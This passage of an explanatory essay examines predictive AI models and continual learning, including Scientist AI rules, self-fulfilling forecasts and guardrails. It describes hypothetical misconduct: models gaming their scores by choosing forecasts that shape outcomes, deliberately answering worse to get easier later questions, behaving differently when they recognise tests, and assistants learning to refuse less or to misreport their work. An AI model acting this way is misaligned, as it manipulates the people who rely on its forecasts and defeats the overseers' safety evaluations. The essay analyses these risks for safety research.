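Here y is the statement whose probability the user wants, x is the evidence in the question, and D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before any data. Neither the training objective nor the choice among saved versions may depend on what happens after people receive the predictions. The developer may later add those events to a larger dataset, as ordinary records, for a new training run, but may not keep whichever version had the lowest error in deployment.

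### Adapting without new weights

A predictor of this kind could adjust to some changes between training runs, because the evidence in a question can include recent cases. Take the central bank that used to raise rates after 80% of high inflation readings and may now do so after only 40%. Suppose the predictor's training left it with a 10% belief that the bank has changed, so it forecasts a 76% chance of a rise. The user then adds ten recent decisions to the question, four of which were rises. A changed bank is more likely to produce that record than an unchanged one by a factor of

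(0.4/0.8)⁴ × (0.6/0.2)⁶ ≈ 46

The odds that the bank has changed shift from 9 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favour, and the forecast falls to 47%. An ideal Bayesian predictor would therefore correct most of its error after ten cases, with no new training. But if it had learned in training to give such a change a probability of only 0.1%, the same cases would lower the forecast only to 78%. A real neural network would only approximate this calculation.

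Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causal mechanisms produce past and future events. This is a natural assumption in physics. If a central bank adopts a new policy, the predictor would have to treat that policy as a change in some hidden condition, such as the committee's tolerance of inflation, that follows rules the predictor could learn from the past.

The 2025 design also limits in-context updating. Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system's own outputs and new observations into each later question could turn it into an agent. A user could still supply ten interest rate decisions as evidence. But a running record of the predictor's forecasts and results, like those in several 2026 forecasting systems, would give it the persistent memory the design is meant to exclude.

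### How competition could win

The case against these proposals starts with the fact that people pay for accuracy. If a model's Brier score worsens by 0.002 for every month since training, the illustrative rate used earlier, a company that retrained yearly would trail a rival that retrained quarterly by 0.009 on average. That is more than four times the margin by which the Polymarket forecaster beat its closest rival.

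Users also want models that learn from them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that doesn't know about software released in March and repeats a mistake its user has corrected a hundred times. It calls the pressure towards models that learn in use "immense".

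A forecasting company could respond to this pressure in small steps:

1. It retrains every quarter instead of every year.
2. It adds questions settled in the past month to the training data.
3. It includes questions on which it had published forecasts.
4. It publishes forecasts from two versions and keeps the one with the better live score.
5. It rewards each published forecast according to the outcome.

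The first two steps need not bring in the company's own influence. The third lets that influence into the data, and the fourth can reward it. But the fourth looks like ordinary quality control, so a manager who had approved the first three might see no reason to object. The 2026 Scientist AI rules would allow the first three steps and forbid the last two.

Rivals can make each step harder to refuse. The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses AI agents that keep learning while in use. It expresses the hope that companies will limit how far an agent can drift from the version they tested. But it predicts that open-source developers will release agents without such limits, and that other companies may follow if those agents are much more capable.

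No one has documented a forecasting company going through these steps, although Cursor's coding agent shows that the last one is practical for a large language model. How much accuracy a forecaster would gain from that step is unknown.

### Why developers might still hold back

Many customers can wait for model updates. A chemist who wants to know whether a compound will dissolve gains little from a model trained this morning. Hourly updates also do little to improve forecasts three months ahead, for the reason given earlier.

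Search also supplies much of the information an old model lacks. But the bots that matched professional forecasters used recent models, so their success is better evidence for combining search with regular model replacement than for keeping the same weights for years.

Developers also do not have to score models on outcomes that their forecasts influenced, since they can train on recently settled questions instead. At the fourth step above, the company could compare its two versions on unpublished forecasts, withholding only as many as a fair comparison requires. Nobody would have acted on those forecasts, so this would seem to respect the purpose of the Scientist AI rule.

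Freezing a model's weights also keeps its safety tests valid for longer. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, current evaluations depend on the tested model being the one people then use. If a safety institute took two weeks to test a model that changed every five hours, the model would have changed about 67 times by the time the report was ready. A bank or hospital that has to justify its use of a model may accept slightly worse forecasts from one that someone has tested.

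These replies are strong for slow-moving subjects but weaker for fast-moving ones. For example, the financial pressure to update a share-price forecaster might be similar to that in advertising, where some companies already update their models within minutes.

### Why freezing may not be enough

A frozen predictor can still influence events, because training on history does not determine how it will behave once people act on its forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein describe several prediction rules that could fit the past equally well but differ once people read the predictions.

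The earlier start-up example shows how much such rules can differ. Suppose 35% of start-ups succeed when nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast p makes the chance of success 0.2 + 0.6p. All three rules below forecast 35% on the historical data.

| Rule the model learned | Forecast once published | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast | 35% | 41% | 0.246 |
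| Predict what will happen once people read it | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Give whichever forecast will score best | 0% or 100% | 20% or 80% | 0.200 |

All three models have the same error on historical data, so the developer cannot use it to tell them apart. The third would influence investors to get a better score, even though its training never rewarded it for influencing anyone. Past records might make the third model's rule easier to learn if they include other forecasters whose predictions visibly changed events.

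Hudson and Treutlein also argue, more optimistically, that training may favour a model that reports its honest estimate over one that chooses whichever forecast would score best. The honest model only has to calculate its estimate, while the other must also work out which forecast would score best, and this extra work brings no benefit on historical data. The two models can differ even when every candidate forecast is accurate. Suppose an 80% forecast would make an event 80% likely, and a 30% forecast would make it 30% likely. The score-maximising model would choose 80% because its expected Brier score is better (0.16 against 0.21), while the honest model would not favour 80% for its score.

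A model might also optimize its accuracy over all future questions instead of on each question separately. It could then give a worse answer now to get easier questions later. Hudson and Treutlein think it plausible that training produces a model that optimizes each answer separately, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests a test for one way a model might use its predictions to influence events. The tester tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The tester then repeats the question but says people will ignore the answer. If the model favours simple experiments only when it expects people to follow its prediction, it may be choosing predictions that are easy to make true. A model that recognised the test could still behave differently in real use.

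The 2026 version of Scientist AI is meant to fill the gap in the historical data. Its training would include questions about what happens if someone publishes a given forecast, along with small artificial settings in which predictions change outcomes. The model would learn such effects as facts, without a reward for causing them. Ordinary software around the model would look for a forecast that stays accurate after publication. If it found several, it would choose among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. In the bank-run example, it could publish the 10% forecast instead of the 90% one because fewer bank runs would follow.

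### What the Scientist AI safety argument covers

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, a small share of the possible predictors with about the same training loss would be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of loss, and C is the most that training can multiply it. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet calculate either quantity for a real system. The argument that C is small assumes that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so live feedback would undermine that argument.

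Frequent retraining would weaken the guarantee even if every run followed the rules. With the same invented numbers, four quarterly runs would have at most a 0.04% chance of producing at least one dangerous predictor. For 365 daily runs, the limit would be 3.65%. (This extension comes from adding up the bounds for the separate runs and is not in the paper.)

The argument for a small R covers harms that require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly deceiving a safety check. But a single forecast might be enough to cause a bank run, even if it is honest and accurate. A guardrail would have to prevent this. It uses the predictor to estimate how much a forecast would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds), and withholds the forecast if the increase is too large.

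Suppose the chance of a run is 10% if the newspaper publishes nothing and 90% if it publishes a 90% forecast. The increase is

ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 4.4

A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the forecast. But a predictor trained on depositors' behavior from a time when hardly anyone read its forecasts might expect publication to raise the chance of a run only from 10% to 12%, a relative increase of 0.2, and the guardrail would let the forecast through. Staleness can therefore make a predictor less safe as well as less accurate, which is a reason to update it even without competition.

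### The wider debate on continual learning

Forecasting is a small part of a larger debate about continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that people become valuable at work partly by building on what they already know, whereas a neural network tends to overwrite what it learned before when it learns something new. Companies hope that a model without that weakness might learn almost any job done on a computer. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The computer scientist Bing Liu was more doubtful, because even the newest methods relied on people to prepare the training data.

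This commercial pressure would exist even if the world did not change, because employers want an assistant that learns how their office works. Some observers doubt that continual learning is necessary. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems with long prompts and search to achieve much the same result. If he is right, the pressure to change weights during use will be weaker than companies' enthusiasm suggests.

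Law could also slow continual learning, although existing rules fit it poorly. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 single out models by the computing power used to train them. A model that gained abilities in use could become more dangerous without crossing a computing threshold. Responsibility would also be harder to assign. If an insurance agent's everyday use gradually taught a model to discriminate illegally, the agent would have caused the change, but the developer would have been better able to foresee it.

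Safety training can weaken similarly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a coding assistant that refuses a risky request, after which the user insists, usually truthfully, that the work is legitimate. If the assistant keeps learning from what satisfies users, it may learn to refuse less often, and its pre-release safety tests would then no longer describe its behaviour. Regular retesting could detect this, but the assistant might also learn to recognise tests. Proposed remedies include limits on how far a model may drift before retesting and detailed logs of what it has learned.

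Learning on the job could also change what a model aims for. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people paid by billable hours becoming less honest about their time. Agents that share a memory could pass such habits to each other. The essay also weakens the case for relying on frozen weights, because an agent with months of accumulated notes may behave differently from the one evaluators tested. According to the essay, companies might compromise by keeping their continually learning agents internal and releasing tested snapshots as often as their evaluations allow.

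These risks are separate from the risk that a forecaster learns to influence events. A model that trains every night to predict the next day's temperatures has changing weights, so old safety tests may no longer describe it, but its forecasts can't alter the temperature. A company might instead replace its model once a year and test each version thoroughly, but always keep the version with the best live score on questions about bank failures. The weights stay frozen between releases, but this selection can still reward versions whose forecasts influence whether banks fail. Rules about when weights may change would apply to the temperature model but would not address this selection.

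### Where the pressure is strongest

Live feedback is most tempting where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes quickly, but it becomes more dangerous the more forecasts influence events. The placements below are judgements because, outside advertising and medicine, hardly anyone has measured how fast that relationship changes or how much influence forecasts have.

| Use | Speed of drift | Predictor's power over the event | What this means for the developer |
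|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of chemical compounds | Slow | None | A frozen model with occasional updates is enough |
| Tomorrow's temperature | Slow | None | Live training cannot reward influence |
| Football results | Fairly fast | Very small | Live training carries little risk of influence |
| Central-bank decisions | Slow, with sudden changes | Usually small | Current evidence matters, but outcomes arrive too slowly for frequent training |
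| Patients' risk of deteriorating | Moderate | Large if doctors act on alerts | Retraining on all outcomes can mislead, so the hospital needs a hold-out group |
| Bank runs | Sudden | Potentially large | Outcomes are too rare for much live training, but one forecast can do harm |
| Clicks on ads | Fast | Large | Companies already train continuously, and influence is part of the goal |
| Short-term share prices | Fast | Large if many investors follow the forecast | Live training is both tempting and risky |

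Among forecasts of world events, the pressure to train on fresh outcomes is probably strongest for widely followed short-term financial forecasts. Market conditions change quickly, outcomes arrive within days, and a small improvement in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Investors who trust a forecast of rising prices may also buy, which helps make it true. Searching for recent news helps less with these forecasts than with others, because prices usually reflect public news before a model can process it.

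Keeping the forecasts private would not necessarily remove the problem. An investment fund that trades on its model's forecasts can move prices without publishing anything. If the fund then trains the model on those prices, the forecasts can affect the training data through the fund's trades. To prevent this, the fund would have to refrain from trading on its forecasts for some training questions, as well as keep them private.
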